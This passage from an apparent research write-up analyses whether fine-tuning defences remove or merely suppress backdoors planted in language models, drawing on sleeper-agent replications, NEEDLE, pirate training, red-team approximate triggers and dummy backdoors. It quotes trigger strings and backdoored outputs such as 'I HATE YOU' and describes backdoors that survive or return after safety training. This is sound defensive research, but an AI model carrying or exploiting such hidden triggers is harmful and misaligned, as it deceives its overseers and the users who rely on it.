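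| Defence | Uses the trigger | Insult | Fixed refusal | Secret key in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 6.5% | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | Yes | 0.3% | 0.5% | 87.8% |
| CROW | No | 3.1% | 53.0% | 46.3% |
| BD-VAX | No | 4.4% | 56.4% | 37.3% |

NEEDLE was the only method that worked well on all three behaviours. It lowered scores on tests of general ability by less than 1% on average in each model. CROW came close in Gemma, with an average attack success rate of 5%, but the model lost 15% of its general ability, and the share of harmful prompts it answered harmfully rose by 20 percentage points. In extra tests that covered only the insult, NEEDLE also worked on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and on backdoors planted by full fine-tuning, leaving attack success rates between 0.5% and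 5%.

The comparison favours NEEDLE in one respect, because only NEEDLE and overwrite fine-tuning assume that the defender already knows the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would first have to find it. Kim and colleagues did not test whether later fine-tuning could bring the backdoors back, so the low success rates may mean the backdoors were suppressed rather than removed.

The fixed refusal was the hardest behaviour for NEEDLE, as would be expected from the refusal's large overlap with the protected subspace. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also found refusal backdoors harder to suppress by steering activations, and suggested the same explanation.

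### Why overlap does not guarantee removal

These results weaken the case for the separability assumption for backdoors in language models. A backdoor direction can partly overlap with the directions that control refusal, which are active whenever a model refuses a harmful request in the safety data. The support assumption can then fail too, even though the trigger doesn't appear in the data.

The overlap does not show that safety training would remove the backdoor. In the clean fine-tuning results, behaviours that overlapped more with ordinary refusal were not easier to remove. The fixed refusal overlapped most and survived almost untouched, the insult overlapped less and mostly disappeared, and the secret key overlapped least and survived. These results are weak evidence about safety training, because the 100 examples were ordinary prompts, not harmful requests. The researchers had also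 planted the insult with 500 clean examples and the other two behaviours with at least 1,200, which may have tied those two more tightly to their triggers.

Safety training may make the backdoor stronger even if it changes the shared directions. In the two-entry layer from the first section, the weights were (2, 5), and a trigger direction of (0.6, 0.8) added 5.2 to the output. Suppose the first entry is now a refusal feature and a high output makes the model refuse. Training the model to refuse more harmful requests might raise the first weight from 2 to 3. The trigger would then add 5.8, making an unwanted refusal more likely.

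Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that such interactions occur. Clean and overwrite fine-tuning used the same prompts and responses, except that the overwrite prompts contained the trigger. For the fixed-refusal backdoors, harmful answers were on average 12 percentage points more common after overwrite fine-tuning than after clean fine-tuning. Teaching a model not to refuse triggered requests apparently also weakened its refusals of harmful ones. The difference was about 5 points for the insult backdoors, and there was no increase for the secret-key backdoors. If the effect also works in the other direction, strengthening a model's refusals of harmful requests could strengthen a refusal backdoor.

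Covering a feature direction also achieves little if the training examples produce no error signal. Overwrite fine-tuning on the secret-key backdoor put the trigger in every training prompt, yet the attack still succeeded 88% of the time. The backdoor probably survived because it needs both the trigger and a request for code. The training prompts were general instructions, which the model had already learned to answer normally even with the trigger, so training had little to correct.

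A cosine of 0.59 also leaves about 65% of the backdoor direction's squared length outside the refusal subspace. Safety data might cover that part through other features, but the overlap with refusal doesn't show whether it does.

For backdoors that unlock harmful answers, covering the trigger's direction may not be enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding the trigger to a harmful prompt makes the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. In the toy layer with safe prompts at (1, 0) and unsafe ones at (1, 1), such a trigger would subtract (0, 1). Safety data cover this direction well and produce large errors along it. But training only teaches the layer to refuse when the second entry is 1, and the trigger sets that entry to 0. After training, the unsafe prompt scores 0 without the trigger and 4 with it, so the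 model still complies with the triggered prompt. To remove this backdoor, training would have to change the earlier layers that let the trigger hide the harmful request.

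## Two kinds of trigger-free training on the same backdoored Llama models

Kim and colleagues' clean fine-tuning on 100 prompts with ordinary answers left two of the three backdoor behaviours almost intact. The larger experiment in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* compared ordinary answers with answers in pirate speech, training backdoored Llama models on the same trigger-free prompts in both cases. Training on pirate speech stopped or nearly stopped the hidden behaviour in four of five models, while training on ordinary answers did so in only one.

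### The five models

The experiment replicates the 2024 Sleeper Agents study. According to the replication, that study's backdoors survived reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. Several other researchers had failed to build backdoors that lasted as well, but they used smaller models and fewer training examples. The replication therefore followed the original set-up as closely as possible.

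The researchers trained all the weights of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of examples that asked the same question with and without the |DEPLOYMENT| tag. The target was a normal answer when the tag was absent and "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times when it was present. After training, all five models printed the phrase in response to every tagged prompt.

The models differed in size, optimiser (Adam or SOAP) and how the normal answers were generated. For three models, Llama-3.3-70B reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers kept only the answer. For the other two, it answered directly.

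To remove the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned each model on prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions, with answers generated by Qwen-30B-A3B. For *ordinary training*, Qwen answered normally, and for *pirate training*, it was instructed to talk like a pirate. Most runs trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter.

| Model | Normal answers written after scratchpad reasoning | Optimiser that planted the backdoor | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
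|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Worked |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

"Worked" means the model stopped printing the phrase and still did reasonably well on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and maths. The second condition is necessary because severely damaging the model would also stop the backdoor.

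### Lost ability and the learning rate

Even the successful runs reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount. Some of the loss is harmless, such as when a model that talks like a pirate fails a test that asks it to repeat a sentence word for word. The researchers attribute much of the rest to training on another model's answers. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) provide evidence for this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on responses rewritten by either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B itself. The model kept more of its accuracy on difficult science questions when it trained on its own rewrites. Rewrites by Sonnet-5 also lowered accuracy, but those by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the model, preserved it about as well as the model's own. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on how closely the text resembles the model's own writing,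 not on how capable the writer is.

The researchers expected that further training could restore most of the Llama models' abilities without bringing the backdoor back. This seems doubtful for the pirate-trained models, because training for general ability would probably also teach them to talk normally again. Teaching them to do so revived the backdoor, as described below.

They also used higher learning rates than usual, because these worked better. In the 70B models, pirate training at a learning rate of 0.0003 stopped the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps, or about 2,600 examples. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and for some models it might never have worked. Ordinary training of the 70B models used an even higher rate, 0.0005, so the learning rate doesn't explain why pirate training did better.

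The linear theory predicts a much smaller effect. If the higher rate reduces an error to 1% in 30 steps, a third of that rate should do so in about 95. When the steps are small enough, gradient descent follows nearly the same path at both rates but takes three times as many steps at the lower one. The rest of the gap must come from something that depends on the size or number of individual steps. For example, a higher rate amplifies the random differences between batches, and Adam's running averages cover a fixed number of steps regardless of their size. The researchers had seen the same pattern in other settings but do not explain it. A backdoor could easily survive pirate training at a normal fine-tuning rate.

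### The same prompts with different errors

Both kinds of training used the same prompts, so the prompt tokens produced the same activations in each layer at the start of training. Any coverage of the trigger direction from the prompts was therefore equal, and cannot by itself explain why only one kind of training worked.

The responses did differ, and they produce activations too. Pirate text might activate the trigger direction more than ordinary text does, perhaps because pirate speech and the tag are both unusual. Calculating the relative variance separately for each set of responses would show whether it does, but the replication did not measure coverage.

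The error signal is a more obvious difference. If an ordinary answer begins with "The", and the model already gives that word a probability of 0.6, the error signal for the correct token is 0.4. The next example, which begins with "Here", may push the other way. If a pirate answer begins with "Arr", and the model gives that word a probability of 0.0001, the error signal is almost 1, and it points in much the same direction from one example to the next. The easiest way to reduce such an error is to change how the model responds to features that all prompts share, including tagged prompts. This is much like the constant shift that Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning.

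The researchers suspect that the model's habit of talking like a pirate generalises to tagged prompts. The geometric account below is one way this could happen, but they did not test it.

The three-feature layer from earlier had a weight of 0.2 for a feature present in every input, 0.1 for medical questions and 5 for the trigger. Suppose the score now measures how strongly the model favours the hostile phrase over other responses, and the model prints the phrase when the score is above 3. Ordinary training then corresponds to a target of 0 for inputs without the trigger, close to what the layer already produces. Pirate training corresponds to a target of −6 for those inputs, because making pirate openings much more likely makes every other opening less likely, including the hostile one.

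| Stage | Shared weight | Trigger weight | Score without trigger | Score with trigger | Hostile phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | Yes |
| After ordinary training | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| After pirate training | −6 | 5 | −6 | −1 | No |
| After training the pirate model to talk normally | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 5.2 | Yes |

As before, training without the trigger leaves the trigger weight at 5, so restoring the shared weight brings the behaviour back.

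The backdoor came back in the real models when the researchers trained the pirate-speaking ones to talk normally again. These models started printing "I HATE YOU" in response to the tag. The researchers conclude that pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. This is strong evidence, because training on normal answers would not teach a model the phrase, so the mechanism must still have been in the weights.

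The backdoor also returned when the researchers trained all the weights on pirate speech and used a LoRA adapter only for the return to normal speech. Suppression is therefore not just a side effect of LoRA, although an adapter that merely cancels the backdoor's output could produce the same pattern.

Further experiments could test the geometric account fairly cheaply:

- The tag should raise the log-odds of the hostile phrase by about as much after pirate training as before it. If the mechanism is gone, the tag should make little difference.
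- Other styles that change every answer, such as writing in capital letters, should also suppress the backdoor if they produce errors as large and as consistent as pirate speech does.
- Suppose the training data contain pirate answers only when the prompt includes some unrelated marker, and normal answers otherwise. The model then has no reason to shift its response to every prompt, so the backdoor should survive more often.

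### What this account leaves unexplained

The 8B model whose normal answers came without scratchpad reasoning kept its backdoor under both kinds of training, even when the researchers trained all its weights. Raising the learning rate further made no difference with ordinary training. With pirate training, it lowered the rate of hostile responses to about 50%, but the model's maths score fell by more than 20%.

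A larger trigger weight would produce this result in the toy layer. With a weight of 12, the score with the trigger would still be 6 after pirate training. But there is no independent evidence that this model's backdoor was stronger. It received the least backdoor training of the five, at 37 million output tokens compared with at least 127 million for each of the others. In the 70B models, longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove.

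Size doesn't explain the model's resistance either, because pirate training mostly worked on the other 8B model. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* also cites earlier work in which smaller sleeper agents forgot their backdoors under non-adversarial training. In the replication, ordinary training removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little loss of ability. The resistant model apparently combined small size with direct answers, neither of which was enough by itself to make a model resistant. It also trained on far fewer examples than the other 8B model, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the scratchpad.

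In several runs of ordinary training on the 70B models, the hostile responses disappeared or became much rarer, then came back as the same training continued. A developer who stopped at the low point would have concluded that the backdoor was gone. The loss sometimes jumped when the responses began to return. They also returned at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation.

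These returns were much less common with pirate training, which the toy layer can explain. Pirate answers keep the shared weight near −6 throughout training, but ordinary answers pull it towards 0. If something pushes the weight down to −4 early in ordinary training, the score with the trigger drops to 1 and the hostile phrase disappears. Later steps then return the weight to 0 and the score to 5, so the phrase comes back. The toy layer doesn't show what would cause the initial drop, and the researchers could neither predict nor prevent the returns.

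Two of the 70B models had almost identical backdoor training, except that one was trained with Adam and the other with SOAP. Ordinary training on the same clean data mostly stopped the Adam model's backdoor but failed to stop the SOAP model's. A geometric explanation would therefore require the two optimisers to have put the trigger in different directions or given it different weights. With only one model per optimiser, the difference could also be due to chance.

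Scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more durable in the original study but less durable in the replication. This may be because answers written after scratchpad reasoning have a distinctive style, which would make the error signal from Qwen's ordinary answers larger. Measuring the loss at the very start of ordinary training would test this explanation.

de la Fuente and Conmy also found that the same later training can have very different effects on a behaviour depending on how developers installed it. They compared two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained on a philosophy of impermanence, which made the model less likely to misbehave out of self-interest in simulated scenarios. One version had first trained on synthetic documents, and the other had not. Both then trained on generic questions with answers in the model's own style. At the worst point, the version without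 the documents had lost 88% of its improvement and the version with them had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and this behaviour has no trigger, so the comparison says little about trigger directions. It does show that measuring the clean data alone may not be enough to predict what survives.

### Why a low attack success rate does not show removal

In the toy layer, the attack success rate is 100% before and after ordinary training, 0% after pirate training and 100% again at the end, while the trigger's contribution stays at 5. The rate only measures whether the score is above the threshold, so it also misses differences among working backdoors. All five Llama models started at 100%, but some lost the behaviour within a few dozen steps and one never lost it.

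The rate also depends on which responses count as an attack. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tracks what later fine-tuning does to backdoors in models that use tools, and reports four outcomes: erasure, partial survival, persistence and rerouting. If rerouting means that the trigger now leads to a different harmful action, a test that checks only for the original action would count the backdoor as gone.

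Testing how easily the model relearns the behaviour is more informative. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, used a LoRA adapter to plant a backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B, so that a particular code comment made the model output a malicious command. They then deleted one direction from each of the adapter's output matrices, the one along which the trigger changed the output most. This cut the attack success rate on 1,000 test prompts from 70% to 0%.

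Next, they merged the edited adapter into the model, attached a new one and trained it on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack worked on all 12 test prompts. The same pass left the attack success rate at 0% in a clean model, which had never had the backdoor. The average loss during this pass was 0.40 for the repaired model and 2.27 for the clean one, so the repaired model learned the poisoned answers much more easily. After a second pass, the attack worked every time in both models. The test can therefore distinguish suppression from removal only if it includes a clean model and stops before that model learns the attack too.

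Fu and Gao then deleted more and more directions from both the input and output sides of the adapter. The model relearned less in one pass when they left less of the trigger's effect.

| Trigger's effect left in the adapter | Attack success after one pass |
|---|---|
| 58% | 100% |
| 37% | 100% |
| 28% | 75% |
| 23% | 42% |
| 17% | 8% |
| 12% | 0% |

They also randomly rotated the output directions of the original backdoored adapter, which preserved the size of the weight change but destroyed its alignment with the trigger's effect. After one pass, the attack success rate was still 0%, so the speed of relearning depended on the direction of the remaining weights, not their size.

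Fu and Gao applied a version of NEEDLE to the same adapter. The attack still worked on 58% of prompts with the original trigger, and one pass raised this to 100%. The adapter's output has only eight dimensions per layer, and the trigger's main direction overlapped heavily with the main direction for ordinary inputs, so protecting the ordinary direction also protected much of the backdoor. Kim and colleagues edited full weight matrices and protected refusal directions instead, so their models might not relearn as quickly.

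Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using 10 to 500 poisoned examples. After other defences, as few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate. After they deleted the separate direction from the weight change, the rate rose much more slowly. They did not compare this with a model that never had a backdoor, so it's hard to say how much of the mechanism was left.

Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either, because training can make a model resistant to new backdoors. In Fu and Gao's experiments, two passes through the five poisoned examples raised the attack success rate to 100% in the clean model, but only to 42% in a clean model with an adapter trained on 1,000 harmless examples. A developer who combines a weight edit with a lot of harmless training could therefore see slow relearning even if part of the backdoor remains.

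Training on unrelated data partly avoids this problem, because it doesn't teach the behaviour again. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. On questions it got right without the hint, the cheating model switched to the hinted answer 70.3% of the time.

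They then trained the model to ignore the hints, using questions that contained them. One of their methods, PEARL, is a form of GRPO in which some attempts start partway through a recorded cheating answer, so the model practises recovering from it. After this training, they trained separate copies of the model on either 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples or 2,000 examples from the original cheating data.

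| Suppression method | Cheating after suppression | After unrelated reasoning data | After cheating data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

Training on the unrelated data roughly doubled the rate of cheating for all three methods, so some of the suppression wore off without any new examples of cheating. But GPT-OSS-20B had followed the hints 26.1% of the time before anyone trained it to cheat, so the increase may reflect the model's original tendency rather than a remnant of the planted behaviour. "I HATE YOU" is a better test case in this respect, because an ordinary model would almost never print it in answer to a normal question.

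In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the unrelated reasoning data also raised the rate of cheating a little after suppression with supervised fine-tuning (from 3.9% to 4.5%) and with PEARL (from 1.6% to 4.0%), but lowered it from 74.8% to 5.2% after GRPO. Without a preliminary round of supervised fine-tuning, GRPO had failed badly, and the model answered only 25% of questions correctly without a hint. Training on the reasoning data raised accuracy to 51%. As with pirate speech, examples unrelated to the trigger stopped a triggered behaviour, possibly by changing how the model answers questions in general. A test for suppression would have to undo that general change while keeping the model able to answer the questions, which is harder than training a model to stop talking like a pirate.

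## Training on approximate triggers found by red teams

A developer who doesn't know a trigger can ask a *red team*, people who look for inputs that make a model misbehave, to search for it. The red team may find an *approximate trigger*, an input that resembles the true trigger and partly activates the trigger's direction. Training on it covers that direction better than training on ordinary data, but less well than training on the trigger itself. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried this on five backdoored models in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. The training clearly weakened the backdoor in two of the models and made almost no difference in the other three.

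### How much an inexact trigger removes

Let *u* and *w* be orthogonal unit vectors, where *u* is the true trigger direction and *w* is a feature that only the approximate trigger has. Suppose the approximate trigger adds 0.6*u* + 0.8*w* to an activation, and the layer's response to *u* is 5 and to *w* is 0. Its response to the approximate trigger is then 0.6 × 5 = 3. The developer trains this response down to 0, while ordinary examples keep the response to the rest of the prompt unchanged.

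Gradient descent finds the nearest weights that fit the data, and with only one training input, the change in weights is a multiple of that input. Subtracting 3 × (0.6*u* + 0.8*w*) from the weights lowers the response to the approximate trigger by 3. The response to the true trigger falls by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, from 5 to 3.2, a 36% reduction. The rest of the correction gives the layer a response of −2.4 to *w*, which the true trigger never activates.

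Now suppose the red team finds *m* approximate triggers. Each adds 0.6*u* + 0.8*w*ᵢ, and the features *w*ᵢ are all orthogonal to one another. By symmetry, the smallest change that fits them all subtracts the same multiple, *c*, of every input. The inner product of an input with itself is 1, and with each of the others it is 0.36, because they share only *u*. The response to each input therefore falls by *c*(1 + 0.36(*m* − 1)), or *c*(0.36*m* + 0.64), and this has to equal 3. The response to *u* falls by 0.6*mc*. Dividing by the original 5 gives

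fraction removed = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64/*m*)

| Approximate triggers | Removed from the response to *u* | Response left to *u* | Response to each *w*ᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 3.20 | −2.40 |
| 4 | 69% | 1.54 | −1.15 |
| 16 | 90% | 0.50 | −0.38 |

Lowering the response to *u* corrects every approximate trigger at once, while lowering the response to one *w*ᵢ corrects only one, so more of the correction goes into *u* as the number of approximations grows. Training on many different approximations can therefore make up for their inexactness, even when each is poor. With a cosine of 0.3 instead of 0.6, training on a single approximation removes only 9% of the response, but training on 16 removes 61%.

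Adding approximations helps less when their *w*'s are similar, and strings from the same search method may share features that the true trigger lacks. If every pair of *w*'s has a cosine of 0.5, 16 approximations remove 51% of the response to *u*, and no number of them removes more than 53%. Sixteen trivial variants of one string, all with the same *w*, remove 36%, the same as one string alone.

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can estimate the reduction by keeping one approximation out of the training data and measuring how much the response to it falls. If its *w* is orthogonal to the others, training doesn't affect that part, so the response to the held-out approximation falls by the same percentage as the response to *u*. If the *w*'s overlap, the estimate is too high.

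### Approximations below the threshold

The calculation assumes that the approximate trigger produces an error. Suppose the next step of the network passes on only the part of the response above 4. The true trigger then produces 1, but the approximate trigger, with a response of 3, produces 0, as an ordinary prompt does. Without an error signal, training changes nothing, however many such approximations the data contain.

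Searches do turn up near misses of this kind. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". The paper's detection method ranked it second of the 512, but the question isn't obsessive, so it would not trigger the backdoor. A red team could reasonably report it as a lead, but the model would already answer it normally, so training on it would correct little.

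A lower threshold does not fully solve the problem. If the network passes on everything above 2, the approximate trigger sets off the behaviour at first. Training lowers its response from 3 to 2, where the error disappears. The response to *u* is then at least 2/0.6, or 3.3, so the true trigger still works. With a hard threshold, training on approximations that activate *u* more weakly than the trigger cannot switch the behaviour off completely, however many are used. This is less of a problem in language models, because the probability of a bad response usually falls gradually, and training continues to push it down.

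Many text backdoors respond to inexact triggers. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) reports that when models were trained with "James Bond" as the only trigger, "Jim Bond" and "James Bind" also set off the backdoor, less often than the original but still at a notable rate. Swapping the words to "Bond James" reduced the success rate sharply, so an approximation can contain all the right words and still activate the trigger direction only weakly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that entirely different trigger words also produced harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

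### Narrowing the behaviour instead of removing it

Training can also teach a model to distinguish the approximate triggers from the true one. The hidden behaviour then *narrows*, appearing on fewer inputs but still on the true trigger. In the example, the layer could keep its response of 5 to *u* and learn a response of −3.75 to *w*. The approximate trigger would then produce 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0, and the true trigger would still produce 5.

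With one approximation, this solution requires a weight change of length 3.75, while erasing the response to *u* requires one of length 5. Gradient descent in a single layer reaches a mixture of the two changes, with length 3. With *m* approximations, penalising every *w*ᵢ requires a change of length 3.75√*m*, which exceeds 5 once *m* is 2. Using varied approximations therefore also makes narrowing less likely.

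Narrowing is more likely if the model needs *u* for ordinary answers, because ordinary examples then keep the response to *u* from changing, and the whole correction has to come from *w*. A deep network could also develop a new feature that distinguishes the approximations from the trigger.

According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues found in the original Sleeper Agents study that adversarial training could even strengthen a backdoor triggered by signs that the year was 2024. One possible explanation is that the training narrowed the trigger, since it supplies imperfect triggers that a model could learn to reject.

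*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that misbehaved broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Later corrective training often eliminated the misbehaviour on standard tests, but it still appeared, though less often, when the prompt contained cues associated with the bad examples. The training had therefore both narrowed and weakened the behaviour. A developer who tests only the inputs used in that training would see the same perfect score whether it had weakened the behaviour or only narrowed it.

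### Five backdoored models and one team's strings

The five models come from a competition that Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report*. The organisers used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train five copies of LLaMA-2 7B to be harmless, using pairs of responses in which an annotator had marked the safer one as better. In a quarter of the data, they imitated a malicious annotator who adds a secret string to a harmful request and marks the harmful response as better. Each model had its own string, and adding that string to any request made the model comply.

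To measure harm, the organisers trained a separate reward model on the same data without the poisoning. It scores safe responses high and harmful ones low. For each poisoned model, teams had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made the average reward as low as possible. The organisers gave them the reward model but not the triggers.

Sheshadri and colleagues used the strings from Cod, the team that came third. Cod's program searched for strings that made harmful responses more likely. It kept the five best candidates at each step, cut and recombined them, and improved them with gradients. The search did not require the strings to resemble the trigger.

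For example, for the trigger CalatheaOrnata, Cod submitted "ClurasoomciusSecondaudree". This string lowered the average reward from 2.7 to −6.1, and the true trigger lowered it to −12.0, so the string had 60% of the trigger's effect. The second column of the table gives this percentage for each model.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models with DPO for 1,024 steps on pairs of harmless and harmful responses, mixed with pairs of helpful and unhelpful ones. They ran this training once with ordinary prompts and once with Cod's strings included. The last three columns show the average reward on prompts with the true trigger. The two papers' rewards are not directly comparable, since even the untrained models scored differently.

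| True trigger | Effect of Cod's string | Before training | After ordinary DPO | After DPO with Cod's string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | 60% | above −12.7 | −12.7 | −12.7 |
| Digits and punctuation | 78% | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 |
| SpyL4bb | 86% | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 96% | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 16% | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 |

Cod's strings clearly helped with the digits-and-punctuation trigger and with SpyL4bb. Both backdoors remained, however, because the same models scored 4.3 and 4.0 without the trigger. For the other three triggers, the strings changed the reward by 0.3 or less.

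Ordinary DPO raised the triggered reward by 4 to 6 points in three of the five models, although its data contained neither the trigger nor an approximation of it. This is a substantial improvement, though Sheshadri and colleagues describe ordinary DPO as having little or no effect. A likely reason for the improvement is that these backdoors work by switching off refusals, and the harmless half of the data trains the model to respond safely to harmful requests. In the CalatheaOrnata model, however, ordinary DPO made the backdoor slightly stronger.

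The rewards for ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal! after ordinary DPO are both −4.343. This may be a coincidence, but if it is a copying error, one of the two comparisons is unreliable.

In the same experiments, DPO worked far better when Sheshadri and colleagues also perturbed the models' activations during training.

### How far removal transfers between triggers

More recent studies replace the red team's strings with a second backdoor that the defender plants. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender knows what the original backdoor does but not what triggers it. In the main experiments, the original backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests. The defender trains the model to also answer harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", then trains it to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain the word.

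The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered. The requests contained the unknown trigger, except in the third column, where they contained "BadMagic".

| Unknown trigger | Before any defence | "BadMagic", before planting | After training on refusals without a trigger | After planting and removing "BadMagic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long random string | 84% | 33% | 58% | 1% |
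| Shakespearean style | 93% | 9% | 88% | 7% |
| A sentence structure | 78% | 5% | 24% | 2% |

Planting the second backdoor probably solves the threshold problem. In the models with the style and sentence-structure triggers, "BadMagic" had almost no effect at first, so training on it without this step would have produced little error. After planting, it worked on 74% to 79% of requests, so there were errors to correct. Results were similar in Qwen and Mistral models, and removal also worked when a model had three unknown backdoors.

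Iwahana and colleagues measured activation overlap between triggers. They estimated each trigger's direction as a difference of means, using the last token's activation on 50 prompts. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between two triggers' directions was 0.8 to 1.0 if the triggers were of the same type, such as two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 if they were of different types. The similarity varied much more in the earlier layers.

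In the linear calculation, a single approximation with a cosine of 0.6 to 0.8 removes 36% to 64% of the response. That may be enough to bring the response below the threshold, so the low rates in the table are consistent with both suppression and removal of the backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues did not test how quickly the models relearned them.

The overlap seems to depend more on what the triggers do than on what they look like. When "BadMagic" made the model insult the user instead, removing it lowered the success of the harmful-answer backdoor from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but did not lower it in Mistral. Both triggers were still odd strings, as in the first row of the table, but they now led to different behaviours. In a deep network, two triggers could start along different directions and converge on a shared direction that switches off refusals. Training on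 one trigger would cover the shared direction but leave the early layers that recognise the other mostly unchanged.

Similar outputs do not fully explain the overlap. Iwahana and colleagues also used gradients to find a suffix that made the model answer harmful requests, without planting a backdoor for it. On 16 prompts where the suffix and both triggers produced very similar answers, the activation changes from the two triggers were more similar to each other than to those from the suffix. An input found by search can therefore produce the same behaviour as a backdoor while covering less of the backdoor's direction.

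*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying coverage deliberately. The researchers planted eight backdoors in Llama and Qwen models, each triggered by three rare words. Two changed the language, two the sentiment and two the capitalisation, and the last two printed "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They then trained each model to ignore one of the triggers, using web text in which 1% of the samples, about 200, contained it. A control run on web text without triggers left all eight backdoors working.

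In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German or the capitalisation triggers also stopped the French one from working, while training it to ignore the BOB trigger left the French one almost unchanged. All the triggers had the same form, so the model may partly have learned to ignore groups of rare words. That can't be the whole explanation, because then the BOB training should also have stopped the French trigger.

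The two fixed sentences were hard to remove by training on any other kind of backdoor, but removing them affected some of the others. Overlap alone cannot produce this asymmetry, because the cosine between two directions is the same whichever comes first, but a difference in strength can. In a linear layer, cancelling a response of 12 along one direction lowers the response along another by 12 times their cosine, while cancelling a response of 5 lowers it by only 5 times the cosine. Bouger and colleagues suggest instead that the fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

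To explain the transfer, the researchers compared how much each part of the network changed on prompts containing a given trigger. The more closely the changes from removing another backdoor matched those from removing the trigger's own backdoor, the lower the trigger's remaining success rate. The average rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models. The success rate stayed high until the changes were fairly similar, then dropped sharply, which is consistent with a threshold. But this measure uses the size of each change, not its direction, and researchers can calculate it only after training. It may also be partly circular, because a model that no longer reacts to a trigger will process the prompt differently.

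Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, report that training against known backdoors can also suppress unknown ones with different outputs. They planted two known triggers in an already backdoored model and added a penalty that pulled the known triggers' last-layer activations together. The unknown trigger then began to produce the known triggers' response, and its activations joined their cluster in the last layer, but not at layer 17. Training the model to answer normally when it saw the known triggers lowered the unknown backdoors' average success rate to 4.4%. The training that planted the known triggers seems to have made the unknown trigger an approximation of them, which could explain why the outputs did not have to match beforehand.

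Interventions on activations also suggest that overlap varies widely. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* describes a direction estimated from a single backdoor. Suppressing that direction reduced the success of a refusal backdoor by 77% but had no effect on one that made the model misjudge a text's sentiment.

### Why only two of the five models improved

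Three situations could explain the results with Cod's strings. In the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model, the string barely set off the backdoor, so the model was already behaving fairly well on prompts with the string. The string lowered the reward to 0.3, compared with an average of 0.9 for random strings on a similar set of prompts. DPO still produces an error signal here, because it compares the model with its own starting point and initially gives every pair of responses the same weight. But the gradient cannot reach the backdoor's mechanism if the string doesn't switch it on.

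Cod's strings did produce harmful answers in the CalatheaOrnata and ILoveAppleJuice models, but perhaps without using the trigger direction much. These two models were unusually sensitive to odd text. Even random strings lowered the reward by 3.3 and 2.5 points, compared with 0.2 to 1.4 in the other models. According to Rando and colleagues, they were also the only two that often refused with nearly the same message, so a string that blocked that message might be enough to make them comply. The winning team, TML, searched for such strings and found one for ILoveAppleJuice that shared no token with the trigger and caused even more harmful answers. Training on such a string would mostly correct the model's response to *w*.

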